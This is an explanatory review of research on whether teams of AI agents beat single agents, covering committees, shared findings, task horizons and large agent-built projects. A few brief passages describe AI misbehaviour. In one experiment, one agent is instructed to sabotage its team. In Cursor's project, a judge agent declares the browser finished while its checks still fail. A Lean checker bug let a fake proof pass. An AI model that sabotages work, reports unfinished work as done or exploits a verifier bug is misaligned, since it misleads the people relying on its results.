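Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 67.0% of them with one attempt. When run as a committee with eight attempts, critics and comparators, it solved 76.4%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking on their own. The committee didn't have access to the tests that decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

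This is the best evidence here that a committee made up only of a weaker model can match a stronger one. But the comparison wasn't at equal compute, since the committee needed eight complete attempts and 40 critic votes for each task, not counting any pairwise comparisons. The stronger models' scores may also come from different test setups, because the same comparison lists nano itself at 69.8%.

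Even with a perfect verifier choosing among its eight attempts, nano would have solved 79.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 82.6% for GPT-5.5. Doubling the number of attempts to 16 would have solved only one more task, raising nano's score to 79.2%.

Nano solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, which means it failed all eight times on about 105 tasks. If it had had an independent 67% chance on every task, it would have solved more than 99.9% of them at least once. Another eight attempts raised the 79.0% only slightly, which suggests that nano could not solve most of the 105 tasks, though it may have had a small chance on some.

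Galanti (2026), in *Agentic Systems as Boosting*, suggests using these figures to decide what to improve. The committee lost 2.6 points by choosing the wrong attempt, which better critics could fix. It lost another 21 points because none of the attempts was right, and to fix that the firm would need a stronger model or more varied models.

### Weaker members can dilute a stronger one

Mixing different models is the obvious way to reduce shared blind spots, but the team then has to recognize which member is right. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four agents with no orchestrator or fixed roles. The agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted.

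They report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member on five benchmarks. "Best member" here means whichever model did best on each individual question, which nobody could know in advance. The firm would compare the team with the best single model instead, and that gap is much smaller:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best member on each question |
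|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

On four of the benchmarks, the ordinary team was within two points of the best single model, well within the uncertainty for 100 questions. It was clearly behind only on MATH-500. But matching the best member is a poor result for four models run through four rounds of discussion.

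When Pappu and colleagues told the team which member had the most expertise on each question, the team beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They say losses of up to 41.1% occur even with this information, but that figure comes from the teams without it. By the same measure, the informed teams' losses ranged from 3.7% to 24.2%. A firm would rarely have such information, so the informed teams' results are mainly evidence that better ways to identify the expert could help.

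On tasks where one agent had all the relevant knowledge, teams did worse than that agent alone, even when they knew which agent was the expert. In one task, agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and one agent received NASA's reasoning about each item. The teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's when they had to work out who the expert was, and 82% higher when they already knew. Human teams given the same information usually match their expert.

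The agents' conversations suggest that teams fell short of their expert member because they compromised instead of deferring to it. In one conversation, the expert explained that a portable heater wasn't very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in temperature-controlled suits. Another agent called these valid points, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three tasks of this kind, teams did significantly worse the more their members compromised and better the more they deferred to the expert. In tests with two, four and eight agents, larger teams also did worse relative to the expert.

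Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they didn't test this. Compromising also had a benefit, since the team's results barely suffered when the researchers told one agent to sabotage them. These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both far behind current models, so newer agents may defer to experts more readily.

Adding a strong model to a team doesn't necessarily make its teammates better at working together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, and all of them scored lower on coordination than the same models did in teams made up of copies of a single model, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Most of the mixed teams did better on the basic tasks, though, so mixing models still had some value.

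The strong model's authority may therefore matter as much as its presence on the team. In Cursor's swarms, the frontier model made the plan and the cheaper workers followed it, while the expert in Pappu and colleagues' teams had one vote out of four. A firm that can afford only one strong agent should probably let it make the decisions.

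## Can agents that share findings solve what separate attempts cannot?

If team@k is no higher than best@k, a team only provides more attempts. The people who think teams add time would then be right about hard problems, and the firm should start its twenty cheap runs separately and keep the best result. If team@k is higher, sharing findings helps, though one agent working for longer might achieve the same gain.

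### The shared-directory experiment

Park and colleagues compared agents that share findings with separate attempts, using as little organization as possible. All the agents in a team run the same model with the same instructions, with no roles or orchestrator. Each has its own context window and working folder, and posts its findings to a log in a shared directory. Other shared files record scores, evidence against ideas, and which approaches agents have adopted from each other.

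A few rules discourage the agents from all doing the same thing. Each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach that differs from those already claimed. It should adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then keep one variation of its own.

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with six to ten levels each. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules, goal and controls by playing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 games, 64 times each on its own and 20 times each in teams of three and five. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level, and every agent had the same number of actions per level.

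Teams of three solved 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Park and colleagues calculated that it would take 13 separate agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. They summarize the result as communicating agents matching about four times as many separate ones.

Teams of five succeeded on only four of the 25 games:

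| Arrangement | Average over 25 games | FT09 | LP85 | AR25 | SB26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 separate agents | 2.2% | 40% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Team of 5 | 8.0% | 100% | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Best of 33 separate agents | 8.1% | 99% | 0% | 52% | 52% |

The single-game figures in the last row come from applying Park and colleagues' formula to the 64 solo runs. The 33 separate agents match the team's average, but by these figures they would do much better than the team on AR25 and SB26 and would never solve LP85.

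The figure of 33 is also very uncertain, because a solo agent solved AR25 only once in 64 runs, and SB26 only once. If it had solved each twice, the figure would have been 21, and if it had solved neither, no number of separate agents would have matched the team. Park and colleagues say the benefit grows with team size but that returns may diminish beyond five agents, as Naam's reading of such curves would predict.

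The evidence is much stronger on LP85, where sharing clearly helped. After 64 failures, a solo agent's true chance of solving the game could still be as high as about 4.6%, but even then it would take 23 separate agents to reach the team's 65%.

### Could one agent do the same with more time?

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a task that needs several improvements in a row. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has made every improvement by itself. A team can use whichever agent is fastest at each stage. If X is the time agent i needs for stage j, the two finishing times are

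T(separate) = min over i of (Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ)

T(team) = Σⱼ (min over i of Xᵢⱼ)

Suppose one agent would need 2, 9 and 3 hours for the three stages of a task, and another would need 8, 1 and 6. Working separately, the faster agent finishes in 14 hours. If whichever agent completes a stage first shares its result, they finish in 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 hours. Two agents are then more than twice as fast as the faster one alone, so the speedup from sharing can exceed the number of agents.

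The advantage of sharing findings grows with the number of improvements a task needs. In Park and colleagues' simplified model, each agent finds the next improvement at a constant rate. Suppose a task needs ten improvements, and five agents each work for half the time one agent would need on average to finish alone. If they work separately, at least one finishes in about 15% of cases. If they share findings, the team finishes in more than 99.9%.

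But as in the earlier example of three insights in a row, one agent given five times as long would have exactly the same chance as the team. The formula therefore doesn't show that a team can do anything that one agent can't do given enough time.

Park and colleagues tested whether a team only adds working time by giving one agent five times the usual number of actions on SB26 and LP85. It never solved SB26, and its success rate was no higher than 10% on any level of LP85. Five separate agents also got further than this one agent, so the extra actions were of little use to it. This is good evidence that a team does more than add working time, but it covers only two games, which Park and colleagues chose because sharing had helped there. They also matched actions, not tokens, and thinking doesn't count as an action, so the amount of thinking may have differed.

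Sharing findings can also expose mistakes. According to *ExComm*, a paper on communication between agents, most intermediate errors in parallel work cause detectable factual conflicts between agents. A single agent working for longer has no other agent's findings to compare with its own.

### Packing shapes and compressing a classifier

Park and colleagues also ran two longer tasks in which agents could measure their progress at any time. In one, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest rectangle they could. The score was the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled. In the other, agents tried to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with at least 99.4% accuracy.

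| Task and model | Best separate run | Best team run | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| MNIST, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (best of 4) | 1,957 bytes (team of four) | 2,461 bytes |

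The three-hour packing test is the fairest comparison because 60 separate runs and 20 teams of three use the same number of agent-hours. However, the 0.945 result is the best of 20 team runs, and Sonnet teams given 24 times as long reached only 0.910, so a firm that runs one team shouldn't expect a record.

The Sonnet teams also beat every solo run of Opus 4.6, a more capable model. However, Sonnet and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same when working alone, so the teams had very little difference in performance to make up.

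A team of four Opus agents held the earlier packing record. The human MNIST program was an open-source model that Park and colleagues rebuilt and compressed themselves, so neither record came from a long human contest.

The logs from the record packing run show how the agents built on each other's work. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the log message without reading the code, then made it fast enough to try every rotation of every piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third added a bonus for touching the walls of the box. The team won because it developed the first idea further than the best solo agent, which had also tried it.

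In the MNIST run, one agent's program was 23 bytes behind the team's best. A solo agent with a better version would probably have dropped it, but this agent combined it with a teammate's design, and the result beat both.

### When separate agents did better

Coordinating slows teams at first, and they need time to make up for it. Separate agents outperformed teams on ARC-AGI-3 until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and on MNIST for about the first hour. When five agents had to share the number of actions normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games that Park and colleagues tested.

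With the full number of actions, teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents. Park and colleagues say separate agents would need 3.8 to 4.9 times the teams' tokens to match them. These figures aren't quite consistent, since the first implies that 33 separate agents would need about 3.3 times as many tokens as a team of five. Either way, a team writes fewer tokens than the separate agents needed to match it, though these counts leave out the tokens agents read in each other's messages.

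Separate agents also did slightly better than teams on the 89 jobs in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A single agent succeeded on 52.5%, a team of two on 60.7%, and at least one of two separate agents on 62.4%. The official tests run only after the agents have finished, and the checks available during the work can miss important requirements. For example, in a job to set up a mailing list, the available check covers subscribing but not delivering announcements. Agents therefore can't easily tell which partial result is worth building on. The task behaves as if it had only one stage, and sharing gives no advantage in the formula.

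The 62.4% success rate requires a perfect verifier. A firm without one would have to pick an attempt at random and succeed only 52.5% of the time, so it might still prefer the team. The difference between the team and the separate agents is small for an experiment with only two team runs per task.

### Anthropic's bug search

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger comparison. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to separate sections of the code and had them work without communicating.

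With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws, almost 13 times as many as the 21 found by the separate ones. But the coordinated agents used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate ones. That works out to about 100,000 tokens per flaw with coordination and 310,000 without it, so the coordinated agents found about three times as many flaws per token.

The search areas differed too. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in each project's core directories, but about half of the coordinated agents' findings were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic says the two methods used about the same number of tokens per finding. Most of the remaining advantage may therefore come from letting agents choose where to look, which a developer could also let separate agents do.

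The two sets together contain 275 different flaws, only 12 of which appear in both. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the coordinated agents found 12 of the separate agents' 21 flaws and missed only nine.

Park and colleagues' formula would predict the similar cost in the shared area. Finding one flaw rarely depends on having found another, so agents have few intermediate results to build on. Anthropic's experiments on dependent work, where agents must build on each other's code, went much worse. The bug search is good evidence that a coordinated team can organize a large search, but not that it can find flaws too difficult for a single agent.

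### When to extend a run and when to start another

A firm with money left over can continue its current run or start a new one. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) measured when each choice is better. The system writes programs together with proofs that they are correct, and the proof checker Lean tests every step.

In its coordinated version, one agent writes a program, and the system splits the proof into parts for other agents to work on at the same time. If an agent thinks its part is impossible to prove, it can request a change to the program. Proofs of unaffected parts can carry over to the new version.

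On a benchmark called Clever, continuing one coordinated run with GPT-5 was better than starting a second for up to 1,200 model calls. For a single agent that worked step by step, a second attempt became the better choice after 22 calls. The coordinated run could use about 55 times as many calls before it was worth starting again because it kept the parts it had proved.

However, the coordinated system solved fewer problems overall with three of the four models. Sixteen separate GPT-5 agents solved 53.8% of the Clever benchmark, while the coordinated system solved 46.6%, even though its limit of 1,024 calls was twice as high. Separate agents also did better with Claude Opus 4.5 (62.1% to 57.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59.6% to 41.0%). Only Gemini 3 Pro did better with coordination, by 1.4 points. The pattern was the same on a second benchmark, Verina.

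Lean is as good a verifier as a team could have, so a poor verifier can't explain the result. The coordinated agents may have lost because each had only eight turns, while each separate agent had 32. Park and colleagues' teams also lost when each member had too little budget to explore. Some of the difference may also come from how the system divides the proofs, a harder job than posting results to a log.

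### Why copies add less than different models

Sharing is less useful when agents have nothing new to tell each other. Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, describe the problem with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and Z everything that the agents write. Then

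I(Z; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X)

The right side is how uncertain the answer is, given the question, and the left side is how much of that uncertainty the agents' output removes. The limit holds for any team, because agents can't remove more uncertainty than there is. The left side is a sum in which each agent's output counts only for what the earlier outputs didn't already reveal, so a copy that repeats its teammates' reasoning adds almost nothing.

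To estimate how quickly a team approaches the limit, Yang and colleagues count effective channels, meaning sources of information that don't repeat each other. If each channel has a chance α of finding any missing piece of evidence, the share still missing after K channels is at most

(1 − α)^K

With α = 0.5, one channel leaves half the evidence missing, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth, so each added channel finds less than the one before. The formula also implies that enough channels will eventually find everything, because it leaves out shared blind spots.

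Nobody can count K directly without knowing the right answers, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from how similar the agents' outputs are. They turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare every pair, and calculate

K* = 2^H

where H is the entropy of the resulting similarity matrix, a measure of how many different directions the outputs point in. K* is 1 if all the outputs are the same and equals the number of outputs if they have nothing in common.

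They tested teams of three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven sets of questions. The table shows the results when agents answered separately and voted. The last two columns are for ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3:

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Highest average accuracy | K* on ARC | Accuracy on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.5% | 1.20 | 81.3% |
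| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Two agents with different models and personas averaged 67.7%, while sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3%. Debate gave similar results. But the figure for identical agents is an average over the three models. A firm would use sixteen copies of the best model, which could beat the mixed pair.

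K* is also an imperfect guide to how much accuracy a team gains. Giving copies of one model different personas raised K* more than using different models did, but raised accuracy much less. Copies told to be a mathematician and a logician write differently but still know the same things.

The results may not apply to today's agents, because the models were small and answered questions without tools. They could share only what they already knew or had worked out. Park and colleagues' agents were also copies, but each played the game or tested its own program, so it had new results to report. The agents' rules for choosing different approaches probably helped too. Park and colleagues warn that if five agents start to behave like two, the team will progress only as fast as two.

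### Harder problems or cheaper search?

Sharing findings let a team solve LP85 with five times the usual number of actions. Neither five separate agents nor one agent given all those actions did nearly as well. So sharing can help a group solve harder tasks with a given number of actions. But LP85 may not have been beyond a single Sonnet agent, because small changes to a single agent can also turn constant failure into success.

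OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case where an agent needed better memory rather than help from other agents. In the game CD82, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had cleared any level after the first. OpenAI then let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense it when it grew too long, and one agent solved all six levels.

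Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, gave each agent something similar to Park and colleagues' shared directory, but for its own later use. Each agent saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it could still read when its context window filled up. With an open-weight model on a single graphics card, the system scored 75.56% on the public competition leaderboard. One agent that keeps good notes may therefore get part of the benefit of a shared log, although Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together.

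Stronger models have also improved scores far more than sharing did. ARC-AGI-3's official score rewards an agent for clearing levels in few actions. If an agent needs twice as many actions as the human baseline, it gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The scores for the newer models come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| System | Score with the standard setup | Score when the model keeps its reasoning |
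|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, alone | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, alone | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, alone | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, alone | 81.2% | not given |

On the same kind of score, Sonnet 4.6 got 3.8% alone and 8.8% as the best of five separate agents, while the best agent in a team of five that shared findings got 13.6%. Park and colleagues used the public games and their own setup, while ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps partly private, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between their results is too large for that to matter much. Sharing also raised the average agent's score, to 8.9%, but Sonnet was still far behind models released later the same year.

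The evidence best supports the view that sharing findings makes search more efficient. When a task has many steps and agents can check each one, the gain is large enough for them to reach results that separate attempts would almost never produce. None of these experiments shows a team finding an idea that its model could not have found alone. Showing that convincingly would require a problem that a team solves but a single agent does not, even with good notes, fresh context windows and as many tokens as the whole team gets.

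The firm should therefore have its cheap agents share their work on tasks like the packing problem, where they can score every change and have hours to improve their solution. For unfamiliar puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, it should buy the stronger model.

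## Does dividing a long task let agents finish work beyond one agent's horizon?

The firm's cheap model can do every part of some long jobs, but it nearly always goes wrong somewhere when it tries to do the whole job in one run. To finish such a job, a team needs to stop a mistake in one part from ruining the rest, but it doesn't need better ideas than its members have.

### Why long tasks fail

Even a small risk of error at each step adds up over a long task, such as migrating a thousand files. The risk matters most when the agent doesn't notice its mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes from programming and computer-use tasks. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of them, and faulty plans another 24%. Only 35% of the faulty actions were new errors. The rest followed from earlier mistakes, because agents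 rarely caught and undid them.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a mistake can stay hidden. If an agent leaves a filter out of its first database query, every later table inherits the wrong numbers, so the tables are all consistent with one another. Agents also tend to patch a problem where it appears instead of going back to check their assumptions.

A long task also fills the context window. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, web agents that succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the window, but they lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. Lin thinks single agents drift because their context has to hold both the overall plan and the details of the current step. Cursor's swarms divide these between planners and workers,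 and Lin suspects that swarms can take on larger jobs more because this saves context than because the agents work in parallel.

Agents also fail for reasons other than a full context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered, and these collapses weren't clearly connected to the context window filling up. Fresh context windows would probably not prevent these failures, so something else has to detect that the agent has gone off course.

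### The half-life model

Toby Ord proposed a simple formula for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a human would take. The chance of success is then

success = 2^(−T/H)

where T is the length of the task and H is the agent's 50% horizon. H works like the half-life of a radioactive material. Each additional H of work halves the chance of success, and doubling the length of a task squares it. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

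The formula would hold if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. It also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth as long. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given how noisy the measurements were.

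Holmes and Schmitt (2026) found in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* that the same curve fits AI attempts at 50 computational mathematics puzzles. They sorted the puzzles into six groups by how long the fastest people took, then compared each model's average success in each group with the curve. The median R² across 22 models was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

But Holmes and Schmitt point out that these puzzles usually depend on one mathematical insight, after which there is little left to get wrong. Ord's explanation should therefore apply poorly to them, yet the curve still fits, so a good fit is weak evidence that a chain of possible mistakes produces the curve.

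### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data with a more flexible formula, known as a Weibull curve. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success = 2^(−(T/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans.

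These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate and put k at about 0.6. On a task eight times as long as its horizon, an agent would then succeed 9% of the time, compared with 0.4% if its failure rate were constant. A person with the same horizon and a k of 0.37 would succeed about 22% of the time, perhaps because people are better at recovering from mistakes.

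Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, each fitting better for seven models. They agree closely for tasks near the 50% horizon, where most of the evidence is, but Ord notes that Hamilton's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as METR's.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, raises the more basic problem that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. The average success rate on two-hour tasks is 55%. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that would drop to 9% on eight-hour tasks, but the average for this mixture is 25%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier kind. Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves, however precisely researchers measure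 them, can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. The runs gave no evidence of a falling rate and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. But in the newer of two data releases, the evidence of a rise disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

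To test that assumption, Zhao had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, calculate chains of numbers in which each number depended on the last. The model received 100 chains in two versions, one with 24 steps and one that continued to 48, and attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop on longer chains. The main cause seems to be that longer chains require a longer list of numbers in the prompt.

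When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about what it was on a short task. This supports dividing long tasks, but only when each new part starts from a correct intermediate result. The models were small and used no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for today's agents.

### Cutting a task into pieces and checking them

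Suppose the firm's cheap model has a one-hour horizon and must do a job that would take a person eight hours. According to the half-life model, its chance of success in one run is 2^(−8), or 0.4%.

Now suppose the firm cuts the job into 16 half-hour pieces. The model has a 2^(−1/2), or 71%, chance of getting each one right. If it does every piece once and nobody checks them, the chance that all 16 are right is 0.71^16, which is 0.4% again, so under these assumptions cutting up the job does not by itself improve the chance of success.

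A verifier that tests every piece and allows up to four tries raises the chance of getting a piece right to 1 − 0.29^4, or 99.3%, and the chance of getting all 16 right to 89%. But if the verifier accepts a tenth of the faulty pieces, the chances fall to 95.6% for each piece and 48% for all 16.

The last column below repeats the calculation with Ord's later estimate of k:

| Method | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
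|---|---|---|
| One run of the whole job | 0.4% | 9% |
| Up to four runs of the whole job, perfect verifier | 1.6% | 31% |
| 16 pieces, one try each, no verifier | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 16 pieces, up to four tries each, perfect verifier | 89% | 75% |
| 16 pieces, up to four tries each, verifier accepts a tenth of faulty pieces | 48% | 34% |

Running the whole job four times allows as much work as trying every piece four times. Checking the pieces still works far better at either failure rate, as it did for the twenty-part program, because a failure wastes half an hour of work instead of all eight hours.

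The effect of dividing a task without checking the work is harder to judge. If an agent's failure rate falls as it works, dividing the task reduces the chance of success from 9% to 0.07%, because each new piece starts again at the higher early failure rate. But Zhao's experiments suggest that shorter pieces can have fewer errors, which would favor dividing the task.

Dividing the task and checking the pieces extend the horizon even with a single agent, and adding agents can shorten the wait. With a constant failure rate, one agent that takes the pieces in turn needs an average of 1.4 tries per piece, or about 11 hours of work in total, again in human time. If the pieces are independent, 16 agents can do them all at once and finish in at most two hours. The chance of success is 89% either way.

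If each piece depends on the one before, adding agents saves much less time. Four agents could try the same piece at once, but the job would still take eight hours, compared with 11 for one agent.

The calculation also assumes that somebody has divided the job correctly. If an orchestrator has an 80% chance of doing so, the 89% falls to 71%. In METR's debugging example, nobody could list the pieces in advance. Dividing the job also can't help with a piece that the model can't do at all.

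Real systems seem to extend agents' horizons. In Holmes and Schmitt's data, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 34 minutes alone and 86 minutes in a system that could, for example, break problems down and retry them. Grok 4 Fast's horizon rose from 19 to 104 minutes. The setups also differed in their tools and number of attempts, so Holmes and Schmitt don't treat this as a controlled comparison.

### A million steps without an error

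Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into the smallest possible steps. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading models could reliably solve it only with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

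In their system, called MAKER, each agent makes a single move and sees only what it needs for that move. There is no outside verifier. The system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has a set number of votes more than any other. It also throws out answers with warning signs such as formatting errors, since the reasoning behind them may be wrong too. If each answer has a chance p of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

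1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

where v is the required lead in votes. Suppose p is 99%. One agent working alone would, on average, make a mistake within about 100 moves. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%.

MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models without extended reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution that a single-agent system can't reach. But the moves have to be made in order, so only the votes on each move can happen in parallel. One model that started each move with a fresh context could produce the same votes one at a time, so the advantage comes from short contexts and voting rather than from having many agents.

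The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, and they acknowledge that a computer program could solve the puzzle. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If the model favored a wrong move at even one position, more votes would make that move more certain to win. MAKER is strong evidence that a modest model can complete very long tasks, but every step was already easy for the model.

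### A compiler and a web browser

Large software projects are a harder test, because agents have to divide the work as they go. In early 2026, a team of 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. According to *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler*, the team wrote about 100,000 lines of code in 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file that marked it as taken, then merged its finished work into the shared code.

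The finished compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, a demanding test because Linux is a large program that the team didn't write. But the experiment used one model and one team size, so it doesn't show how much the 16 agents added. They averaged 125 sessions each. One agent might have managed all 2,000 sessions one after another, but it would have needed about 16 times as long.

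Cursor's browser was a larger project with a weaker check. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that hundreds of agents worked for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was finished. When Cursor announced the browser, the code was failing its automated checks and had no build instructions.

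Cursor added instructions within days, and Willison got the browser to run. It displayed Google's home page and his own site mostly correctly, with obvious glitches. He was impressed, because he hadn't expected a browser of this quality until 2029.

The contrast between the working compiler and the glitchy browser fits the worked example, in which a verifier that misses some mistakes greatly lowers the chance that everything works. But the two projects also differed in difficulty, models and organization, and neither included a single-agent run on the same budget. They show that teams can produce programs far longer than one context window could hold, but they don't show that a team was necessary.

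### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem comes closest to the worked example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents produced the first formal proof in 11 days. Anthropic says people had expected the work to take years. The proof has about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean code.

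Dividing the project made the work small enough for individual agents. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Willison put the largest context windows in early 2026 at around a million tokens. The whole project would have filled about 6,000 windows of that size, but the work for an average theorem would have fit in one.

Lean checked every proof, so a mistake in one theorem couldn't spread unnoticed to the others. But Lean can't check whether an unproved statement is true. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and this caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent also noticed that a lemma another agent had estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem expected to take months.

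*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed that a bug in the proof checker Lean 4.33.1 let it accept a fake proof of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had also run two independent external checkers on its proof, so the result didn't depend on Lean alone.

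Anthropic's first attempts failed, despite having many agents and a good verifier, because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work and forgot which theorems depended on which. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps every statement in a shared graph, linked to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could look up in the graph which statements were ready to work on, without remembering the whole project.

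Anthropic's evidence therefore compares two ways of organizing a team, not a team with a single agent. One agent could in principle have worked through the graph alone, but it would have needed more than a year, assuming the team had 36 agents working constantly. In a smaller project, agents running on three personal subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize another major theorem, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

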